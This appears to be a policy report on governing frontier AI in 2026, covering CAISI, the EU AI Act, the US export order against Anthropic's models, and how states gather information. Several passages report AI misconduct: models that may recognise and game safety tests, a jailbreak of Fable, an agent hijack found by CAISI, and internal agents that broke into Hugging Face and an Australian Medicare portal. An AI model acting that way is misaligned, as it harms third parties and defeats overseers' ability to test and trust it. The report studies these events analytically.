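In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. The White House forced him out after four days. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was already in open conflict with the company. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

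Chris Fall took over the same month. He had a doctorate in neuroscience and long government experience, including running the Energy Department's Office of Science, but he did not come from an AI laboratory. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give CAISI their new models for testing before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement was removed from the department's website within a week. Hindustan Times attributes the removal to White House instructions, and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among the officials who halted the published assessments in June. Some of his colleagues complained that the new executive order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

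Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the administration gave no reason. That month it also launched Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and left CAISI off the list of participants, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman became acting head of the centre while remaining director of NIST.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had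 no permanent leader, according to the same story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Then Cairncross was fired too. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person familiar with the change, who said President Trump supported the firing because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. His successor, Kirsten Davies, had run cybersecurity at large companies and information technology at the Pentagon. So the staff the administration had moved closer to power had to start again under a new superior within weeks.

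Outsiders have not been able to follow the work through the White House either. In November, Cairncross's office declined to release key documents on the voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement to settle a request by the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Is expertise enough?

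People who believe that expertise is enough can point out that a developer that learns of a serious flaw usually wants to fix it, even if whoever found it has no authority. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes how developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards before release. This is persuasion in Lindvall and Teorell's sense.

It works less well where the government makes the decision. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them for nearly three weeks. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days before, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities and later met the company. Yet Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which it attributes to a contest among presidential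 advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Transformer's account relies partly on unnamed sources, and nobody knows what the government would have done without the tests. Still, if the department that houses CAISI could take the year's most drastic action against an AI developer without giving the centre's tests much weight, technical skill alone was not enough to give CAISI influence over the decision.

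The same article compares AISI's record with CAISI's. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Companies may leave out findings that a government wants to keep secret, which weakens this evidence. AISI also has more staff, more money and better connections, and the comparison can't show which of these explains the difference.

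CAISI's own history separates skill from influence a little better. It kept testing through the summer with many of the same specialists, but it lost its director, its publications and its place in new projects. Its influence shrank, though its skill did not obviously decline. But some staff left during the year, and if the centre keeps losing standing, more of its specialists will probably leave.

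Skill at testing and the authority to act on the results are each worth little without the other. Suppose testers find nine out of ten dangerous flaws, but officials act on only one finding in ten. The government then deals with 9% of the flaws. Perfect testing would raise that to 10%. If officials instead acted on half of the findings, the figure would be 45%. If they acted on every finding but testers found only one flaw in ten, 90% of the flaws would still go unaddressed.

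Washington has the second problem too. Jay Clayton, whom Trump chose in October to lead the Super Intelligence Force, has no background in the technology industry (AFP, *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). None of the four officials named to lead the force comes from CAISI or the Commerce Department. Generalists can run such a body well if specialists advise them, which is a strong reason to keep specialists nearby.

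Britain no longer relies on one institute. Its 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control, £70 million for a centre at the National Cyber Security Centre to find weaknesses in the country's systems, and £165 million for AI and biosecurity, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. These bodies can act on what AISI discovers. They will also compete with it for staff and for its place in government, as the security agencies did with CAISI.

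### Who should control the testers?

The first argument for political control is that officials can't decide what to do from test results alone. A model that can find flaws in banking software is useful to both thieves and banks. Deciding whether to delay it means weighing harm to some people against benefit to others, and perhaps against the risk that a foreign competitor develops one first. Voters can remove a president who weighs these badly, but not a head of evaluations. Weber himself feared that expert officials would dominate their political masters, partly by keeping what they knew secret.

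Security officials also have a legitimate interest in what CAISI publishes, because a detailed report on how a model carries out cyberattacks might help an attacker. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. According to ABC News, others argue that being close to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. AISI's experience partly supports this argument, because much of its influence comes from people like Leung who work directly with ministers.

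Supporters of independence worry most about whether people will believe the results. Critics of the new arrangement fear that officials could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Officials could also exaggerate a finding to hurt a company that the president dislikes. After the blacklisting of Anthropic and the removal of Burns, if staff who answer to the White House reported a bad result for an Anthropic model, it would look suspicious even if it were accurate. Economists make a similar argument for independent central banks, because a government that can manipulate monetary policy before an election will struggle to convince people that it won't, even when it doesn't intend to.

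Political removals also damage recruitment. Very few people have led research on frontier models, and nearly all of them learned to do it at a handful of companies. A government may reasonably keep a former Anthropic employee away from tests of Anthropic's models, as regulators do with other conflicts of interest. But if it dismisses people just for having worked there, it loses much of the small group it most needs and warns the rest that they could be dismissed over their own former employers.

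Much of the disagreement goes away if the government has one body establish the facts and another decide what to do about them. American transport has worked this way for half a century. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot regulate anyone. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because investigators could hardly be independent inside a department they might have to criticise. The board publishes its reports, and the transport secretary has 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt a recommendation addressed to it. The secretary may refuse, but by the board's own count, recipients adopt more than four in five of its recommendations.

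The analogy is limited because crash investigators study something that has already happened, while AI testers often describe harm that may never occur. Test results may also need a secret version for officials and a shorter one for the public. But this arrangement leaves the decision to politicians and makes it hard for them to hide the evidence.

Congress has been considering a weaker form of protection. The House bill that would write CAISI into law also calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency there. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's main mission of promoting growth can conflict with testing for danger. Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish and might attract staff who want some job security. Legal status alone would not have made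 anyone read the Mythos tests in June, though a right to publish and a duty on the Commerce Secretary to reply would have come closer to doing so.

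## Is weak oversight a lack of legal power or of will?

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, yet in June 2026 its Commerce Department forced two of the world's most capable models off the market in one evening. The European Union has been able to fine AI developers since August, but by early December the Commission had announced no fine or restriction. So a government can act without a law written for the purpose, or leave the strongest parts of such a law unused for months. Outsiders can't tell from inaction alone whether a government lacked the power to act or the will.

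### From private contracts to public powers

Besley and Persson wrote about legal capacity with courts, judges and registers of property and credit in mind. A bank will lend to a stranger only if it expects a court to make the stranger repay or hand over the collateral. Better courts therefore lead to more lending and higher incomes, which give the government more to tax. Besley and Persson measured legal capacity with figures such as the amount of private credit in an economy and ratings of how well courts enforce contracts.

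In a contract dispute, the state acts as a referee. The party that lost money notices the loss, brings the case and supplies much of the evidence. AI oversight often lacks such a party. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a model helped the attacker, and before a model is released there is no victim. The state has to start the case itself, so it needs powers to demand documents, test a model, stop or restrict its release, and fine the developer.

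Courts matter for both kinds of legal capacity. They can hear private claims after an AI system causes damage, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions one lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. They also decide whether a regulator has acted lawfully.

Predictable enforcement matters too, because a harsh penalty changes behaviour only if it falls mainly on those who disobey. Suppose a restriction costs a developer $300 million in lost sales, and the government restricts 50% of developers that skip a safety test but only 10% of those that do it. Doing the test cuts a developer's expected loss from $150 million to $30 million, so the test is worth up to $120 million to the developer. If the government instead restricts 40% of the developers that do the test, its value falls to $30 million, although the penalty is the same.

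### What the EU can do, and what it has done

The AI Act gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, several powers over general-purpose models. It can ask a provider for documents and information. If these don't show whether the provider is complying, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can require access to the model and evaluate it. It can then ask the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers to fix a problem during talks about these measures, the Commission can make the promise legally binding.

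Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before imposing a fine, it must show the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, fines can reach 7% or €35 million, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of general-purpose models were subject to their main duties, including technical documentation and a summary of their training content, for a year before the Commission could fine them.

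So far the Commission has used the mildest of these powers. Mätzler reports that the requests of 24 August went to model providers generally, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, and that the AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. All the companies answered, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Some news outlets called these requests an investigation, but Virkkunen told journalists that the office always begins with requests for information and could open investigations later, ECO reports.

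The Commission's legal position is less secure for models that are still in testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from models under test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the Act applies once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. This is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, but a developer could reply that an accident during testing is not a sale. If a court agreed with the developer, the EU would have strong powers over finished models but very little power over testing, when these incidents happened.

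The fining procedure was also unfinished in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. By then the model would probably have been out of use for years. The company would still have to pay, but a late fine would not help people the model had already harmed.

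Four months of letters is too short a record to show that the Commission is weak or timid. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took two years to fine the social network X €120 million after opening proceedings in December 2023. The signatories of an open letter that Uuk summarises want the Commission to go further with AI developers, through evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

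### The American order of June 2026

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes Fable 5 as a version of Anthropic's Mythos model with extra guardrails for public use. In June, a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around these guardrails, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic, however, wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

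At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but never to control access to an AI model. He cited two legal grounds:

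- A regulation that lets the department require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. It is also doubtful that using a model from abroad is an export. A model consists of weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy, but customers never receive them. They only send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, that the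 Commerce Department took the view in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power.

Before the order's text was public, Rozenshtein (2026) considered its legal basis plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for carrying out a cyberattack could count as such information. The government could also argue that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on enough of the original's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both arguments weak. Lutnick restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers, and under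 existing rules, giving a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard article's view seems the better reading of the law as it stood.

An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. He said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The European Commission could have made similar promises binding under the AI Act, but the United States has no AI statute that would let Lutnick do the same.

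Lutnick signed the letters, but others seem to have had much of the say in the decision. Transformer reports that Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were among the people who influenced it, and that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access.

### Two kinds of power over one industry

| Power | European Commission | US federal government |
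|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes, under the AI Act; used since August 2026 | General investigative powers, but no AI statute |
| Test a model | Can require access | By agreement with the developer |
| Stop or restrict a model | Yes, after a set procedure | Export licence on disputed grounds; used in June 2026 |
| Fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | For breaking an export order, but not for an unsafe model as such |

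The June order resembles what Mann called despotic power, because officials acted against one company without notice or a published standard. They were still far more constrained than Mann's Red Queen. Lutnick had to cite a statute, a customer could sue, and the government negotiated with Anthropic throughout the ban. But Congress has exempted export controls from the usual rules for challenging government agencies in court, so a plaintiff has to show that officials exceeded their legal authority or violated the Constitution. That gives the executive more freedom than it has in most kinds of regulation.

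It is harder to say how much infrastructural power the order showed. A single letter was enough to stop Mythos and Fable worldwide, because Anthropic controlled access to them and wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. This counts against the R Street Institute's argument that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints, though that argument would be much stronger for a model whose weights anyone can download.

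The order was also crude. It was supposed to keep the models from foreign nationals, but it cut off every American customer too. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, which allows the US Treasury to freeze one person's account without closing the bank. The Commerce Department had no comparable way to reach individual users of an AI model, so it could shut down the whole service but couldn't carry out the narrower policy it had written.

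The EU has stronger legal powers where the United States was weak in June. It can do anything from sending a letter to ordering a recall, so it can match its response to the problem, and companies know roughly what may come next. But a statute can't guarantee the ability to carry out decisions, which is what Mann calls infrastructural power. The AI Office has shown that developers answer its letters, but it has yet to require one of them to do something expensive. How far it could enforce such a demand on an American company depends partly on the reach of EU law abroad.

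### Unable or unwilling

Inaction is weak evidence of whether a government can't regulate or chooses not to, because it is likely in either case. Suppose a government that doesn't want to regulate does nothing 95% of the time, and one that wants to but can't does nothing visible 90% of the time. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely and then sees nothing happen should raise the probability of choice only from 50% to about 51%.

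Fukuyama's distinction in *State-Building* (2004) between the scope of a state's activities and its strength within that scope is a better place to start. The two can vary separately, so a state can do few things well or many things badly. He also warned that they can decline together, as happened in the 1990s when many governments followed advice to do less and weakened their ability to do the tasks they kept.

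A choice not to regulate AI can cause the same kind of loss. If the United States leaves oversight to companies for five years, it will have no inspectors with enforcement experience, no settled procedures and no court rulings on what a regulator may do. A future president who wanted to regulate would then be unable to do so quickly.

In 1979 the political scientist David Baldwin examined the "paradox of unrealized power", in which a country with vast resources fails to get its way against a much weaker one, as the United States did in Vietnam. People usually explain such failures by a lack of will or skill in using those resources. Baldwin objected that this explanation can excuse any failure. Often the resources were the wrong kind for the job. A bomber loaded with nuclear weapons is useless to a commander who needs a conventional strike in the next ten minutes. Lindvall and Teorell conclude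 from this that we cannot judge a state's power by its resources alone. If we look only at America's wealth, courts and intelligence agencies, we may therefore overestimate what Washington could do about an AI developer tomorrow, however determined it was.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In Fukuyama's terms, the accord shows how little of this job the federal government has chosen to take on, not how well it would do the job if it tried. If the companies would have adopted the same controls anyway, the accord isn't an exercise of power by Dahl's definition.

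The federal government probably isn't held back only by a lack of means, since it has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to order developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Some lawyers doubted that the law gave him that power, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before a court had tested it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces his administration's policy since then. In July 2025 the administration promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and that December Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

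The answer can differ by branch of government. Only Congress can give the executive the power to fine developers for unsafe models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a broad AI bill in 2026, but it stalled in part because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws, Transformer reports. Some members of Congress evidently wanted federal rules but couldn't agree on them. Weak oversight by the executive is therefore partly a lack of legal power, even if White House policy has been restraint.

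The government may also have been willing until the companies changed its mind. After Anthropic gave a few partners access to Mythos in April, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said officials were studying an order to ensure powerful models were "proven safe" before release. But the order Trump signed in June made government testing voluntary. Officials may have weighed the drawbacks of compulsory tests and chosen against them. But if the companies had enough influence to block the tests, the government lacked autonomy, and new legal powers wouldn't help until it had more.

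### The case for restraint

A government could have good reasons to choose restraint. The technology changes quickly, and a detailed statute might require tests that are obsolete before the first inspection. Rules can delay useful products or drive work to other countries, and American officials worry above all about losing ground to China. The states are also trying out different rules, so Congress can wait and copy what works. CSIS finds that the heaviest proposals failed, including a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, while lighter laws on publishing safety plans passed in California, New York and Illinois. There is still little agreement on outside audits, which a few states have written into their bills and others have dropped.

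Restraint has not given companies a calm, predictable environment, which weakens the case for it. Anthropic had let the US government and AISI test Fable's safeguards before release, and a few weeks later it lost the model to a government order over a jailbreak it considered trivial. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models. The order looks less arbitrary in Sacks's account, in which Anthropic refused a reasonable request, but other developers still could not have learned from the order what to fix. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, which left officials choosing a private company's customers without a published rule.

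The companies have asked for more legislation. In its June statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that leaders of both companies again called for tighter rules in late November. Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because smaller rivals find it harder to afford, so their support doesn't prove that the rules would be good, but it weakens the claim that the leading developers couldn't operate under them.

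### Telling the difference

Evidence about whether a government is unable or unwilling to act usually comes from cases where it has tried, or where its preferences have changed while its resources stayed the same.

The administration had the same agencies and laws in June 2026 as in March, but it had become much more worried about cyberattacks. It then restricted two models within days of hearing about a jailbreak. Its earlier inaction was therefore at least partly a choice. The order was crude and had a weak legal basis, which suggests that the administration also lacked better tools.

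The EU is an example of a government that tried to regulate AI and fell short. It had planned to apply its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, from August 2026, but in July it postponed most of them until December 2027 and some until August 2028. According to Legal 500, lawmakers said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Companies had also lobbied for a delay, so lack of capacity may not be the only reason. But the standards were in fact late, and the EU went on to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on schedule, which suggests it still wanted to regulate AI.

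A government that wants to regulate but can't will usually ask its legislature for money or legal powers. The Trump administration asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget, but the legislative plan it published in March 2026 called for a light-touch federal law that would override state rules. These requests suggest that it wants better information about frontier models and their developers, but not much more power to command those developers.

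The accord will give outsiders another chance to tell whether oversight is weak for lack of legal power or of will. If one of the six companies dismisses its external auditor and ignores the White House's objections, the government will have shown that it wanted compliance and couldn't get it. If officials know about the dismissal and say nothing, lack of will becomes the more likely explanation. But they may not find out, as the AI Office's trouble with incident reports suggests.

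## What must a state be able to see, and how can it see it?

A government that wants to know whether an AI company has trained an undeclared model or dismissed its auditor usually has to ask the company. Early tax collectors relied on taxpayers in much the same way. Over several centuries, states built records that let them check what people told them. Researchers have studied how states did this and how well it worked.

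### Making society readable

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott asked how officials in a capital came to know anything about people they would never meet. A premodern village made sense to its inhabitants but not to a stranger, because villagers might have no fixed surnames, measure grain in a local basket and share out land by unwritten customs. States gradually imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers, which let officials tax or conscript people from a list. Scott called this visibility to the state "legibility", and a state gets it by changing the society as well as by training better officials.

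Scott also warned that simple records leave out things that matter. From the late eighteenth century, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, because they could count the timber easily and sell it at a predictable price. The first crop did well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and varied plant life that kept the soil healthy.

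The EU's AI Act relies on a simplification of this kind. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross that threshold. Counting operations is far easier than measuring danger. But a model below the threshold may still be unusually good at cyberattacks, so the Act also lets the Commission designate such models as systemic risks.

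### Measuring what states know

Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020), in *The Lay of the Land*, built an index of information capacity for 85 states from 1789 onwards (the accompanying codebook counts 86). It covers five institutions:

- a reliable census
- a regular statistical yearbook
- a civil register of births, marriages and deaths
- a population register, which keeps an up-to-date record of every resident
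- a government agency for statistics

In an early draft of *The Lay of the Land*, Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2016) count institutions rather than results because measures such as crime rates or tax receipts mix up a state's capacity with its effects. Information is also useful for almost anything a state does, from conscription to vaccination.

The scoring rewards states that keep their knowledge up to date. STANCE's *Information Capacity Dataset Codebook* (2019) gives a state 30 points for a census drawn from a population register, 20 for a modern census that records each person separately and 10 for a simpler count. Ten years after its last census, the state starts to lose a point a year. A country that ran a modern census in 1950 and never ran another would reach zero in 1980. A yearbook is worth 10 points and loses one for each year without a new edition.

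Brambor and colleagues combine the five scores with an item response model, a method that examiners use to estimate a pupil's ability from a set of answers. For an institution that a state either has or lacks, the usual form is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the probability that the state has the institution, θ is the state's underlying information capacity, b is how difficult the institution is to establish, and a is how sharply it separates well-informed states from the rest. If b is 1 and a is 2, a state with a capacity of 1 has a 50% chance of having the institution, and one with a capacity of 2 has an 88% chance. The census and yearbook scores have several levels, so they need a separate difficulty for each. The model estimates all these values together from the pattern of institutions across states and years.

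Brambor and colleagues found that states that gave more people the vote tended to have higher information capacity, but states where political competition increased did not. Research on taxation had found a different pattern, so the conditions that help a state build a good tax office may not help it build good records. The 2016 draft gives a possible reason for the link with voting. The United States held its 1790 census to share out seats in Congress fairly, and many supporters of the British census hoped that statistics would guard against corrupt government. People with a vote have some reason to want the state to count them. But the link is a correlation, and other changes in the period could have produced both wider voting and higher information capacity.

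### Counterparts for AI

Each of the five institutions has a rough equivalent in AI oversight.

| Institution | AI counterpart | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Census and population register | Register of developers and large training runs | The EU requires notice above its computing threshold; the US has no federal register |
| Statistical yearbook | Regular reports by developers | Mostly company policies, plus some US state laws |
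| Civil register | Record of incidents involving each model | The EU receives incomplete reports; Australia is considering a duty to report |
| Statistical agency | A public body that tests models | AISI, CAISI and the AI Office |

The United States briefly had part of a register under Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked.

Frontier developers are easy to list because there are so few of them, but the small number makes other parts of monitoring harder. An AI register that misses one training run in a hundred may miss the dangerous one, while a census with the same error rate would still get the population total nearly right. Statistical agencies protect the people they count by publishing only totals, but this would hardly work for AI. If only two companies reported their computing use, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

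Companies guard this information closely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons not to publish the information, but weaker reasons not to share it with the government. Tax offices hold sensitive records on every large company and can punish officials who leak them. Still, a leading AI company's training methods are worth far more to a foreign spy than most tax returns, so any agency that held them would need very good security.

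Testers face a problem that census takers don't, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train models not to take "covert actions", meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that the models may also have become better at recognising tests. Suppose the original model never recognised a test, and the new one behaves perfectly when it does and exactly as before when it doesn't. The new model would have to recognise 97% of the tests to account for the whole improvement. The training therefore probably did some good, though the test scores can't show how much.

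A tester who knows more about a system can test it better. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked. The team later found two security flaws that it first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time.

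Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. That is too late to catch accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in. To learn about development, a state needs information from somebody who is there or keeps the records.

### Why people declare their wages

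The best evidence on how much tax offices gain from employers' and banks' reports comes from Denmark. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

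In the 2010 working-paper version, the audits found an evasion rate of 0.3% on income that an employer, bank or other third party had already reported, and 37% on income for which the authority had only the taxpayer's own report. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so the overall rate was only about 2%.

After an audit or a threatening letter, people declared more of their self-reported income but no more of the income that third parties reported, presumably because so little of that had gone undeclared.

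Some of the gap may reflect the kind of people who choose self-employment, since third-party reporting was not assigned at random. The auditors will also have missed some cash payments, so the true rate for self-reported income could be higher than 37%. But differences in character are unlikely to explain why one rate is more than a hundred times the other. Most Danes who declared their wages in full would probably have been caught if they had underreported them.

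An employer is a good source of information about wages because it knows what it paid and has little to gain from hiding it. It can deduct wages from its taxable profits, so leaving some out usually raises its own tax bill. If it kept a second set of books, it would also have to trust every worker who knew about it.

Information this good could deter the developer considering an untested release, which would comply only if its chance of being caught and fined in full was above one third. If a third party's reports exposed nine out of ten untested releases, that chance would still be 45% even if the Commission let half of those companies off.

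### Cloud providers as informants

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud computing companies take on a role like the employer's. Developers train frontier models in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many rent the chips because building such a centre costs so much. The provider bills its customers, so it knows who they are, which chips they used, how many, and for how long. It also monitors power consumption and traffic between machines. From this it can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and estimate how many operations the work took.

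The estimate is the number of chips × maximum speed per chip × share of that speed used × time. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40% of that speed. The total is about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the EU's threshold. If the provider knew only that the share was between 20% and 60%, the total would be between 3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold, so the provider could report the run without inspecting the customer's code.

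Customers could try to mislead the provider by giving a false identity or rearranging the work to look like something else, though Heim and colleagues expect the disguise to slow the work down. Billing records, however, are very hard to falsify. A developer could also split its training between several providers so that none of them saw a large run. A government that collected every provider's reports could add the parts together, which is a good reason for it to hold the register itself.

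The cloud company normally can't see a customer's code or data, so it could tell the state that a powerful new model was on the way, but not whether the developer had run a particular safety test, such as one for skill at cyberattacks. A technique called confidential computing might one day let a customer prove that it had run a test without revealing anything else, but it needs more development.

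The comparison between cloud providers and employers is weakest on independence. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it is like a self-employed person reporting their own income. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues want reporting duties to apply even where the provider and the developer are the same company. That would create a legal record and make false entries an offence, but it wouldn't create a second party with different interests.

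A financial tie doesn't always stop a company from reporting a problem. Amazon supplied Anthropic with computing power and owned a stake in it, but still told the US government about the Fable jailbreak. Amazon could not have found that flaw through its billing records.

Biden's revoked order also called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. The Commerce Department proposed rules for this in early 2024.

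### The break-in nobody noticed

Cloud records would have been little use in the incidents that most alarmed governments in 2026, because an agent that breaks into a website uses computing power in much the same way as one that only reads it. In June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November.

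| Date (Australian time) | Who learned of it |
|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody; the agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, in a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
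| 17 September | Advisers to the responsible minister |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The public |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. For up to 54 days OpenAI had not recorded the breach, for at least 29 it knew but had told no one in the Australian government, and for the last nine the news was moving through the bureaucracy. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay and that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

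Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

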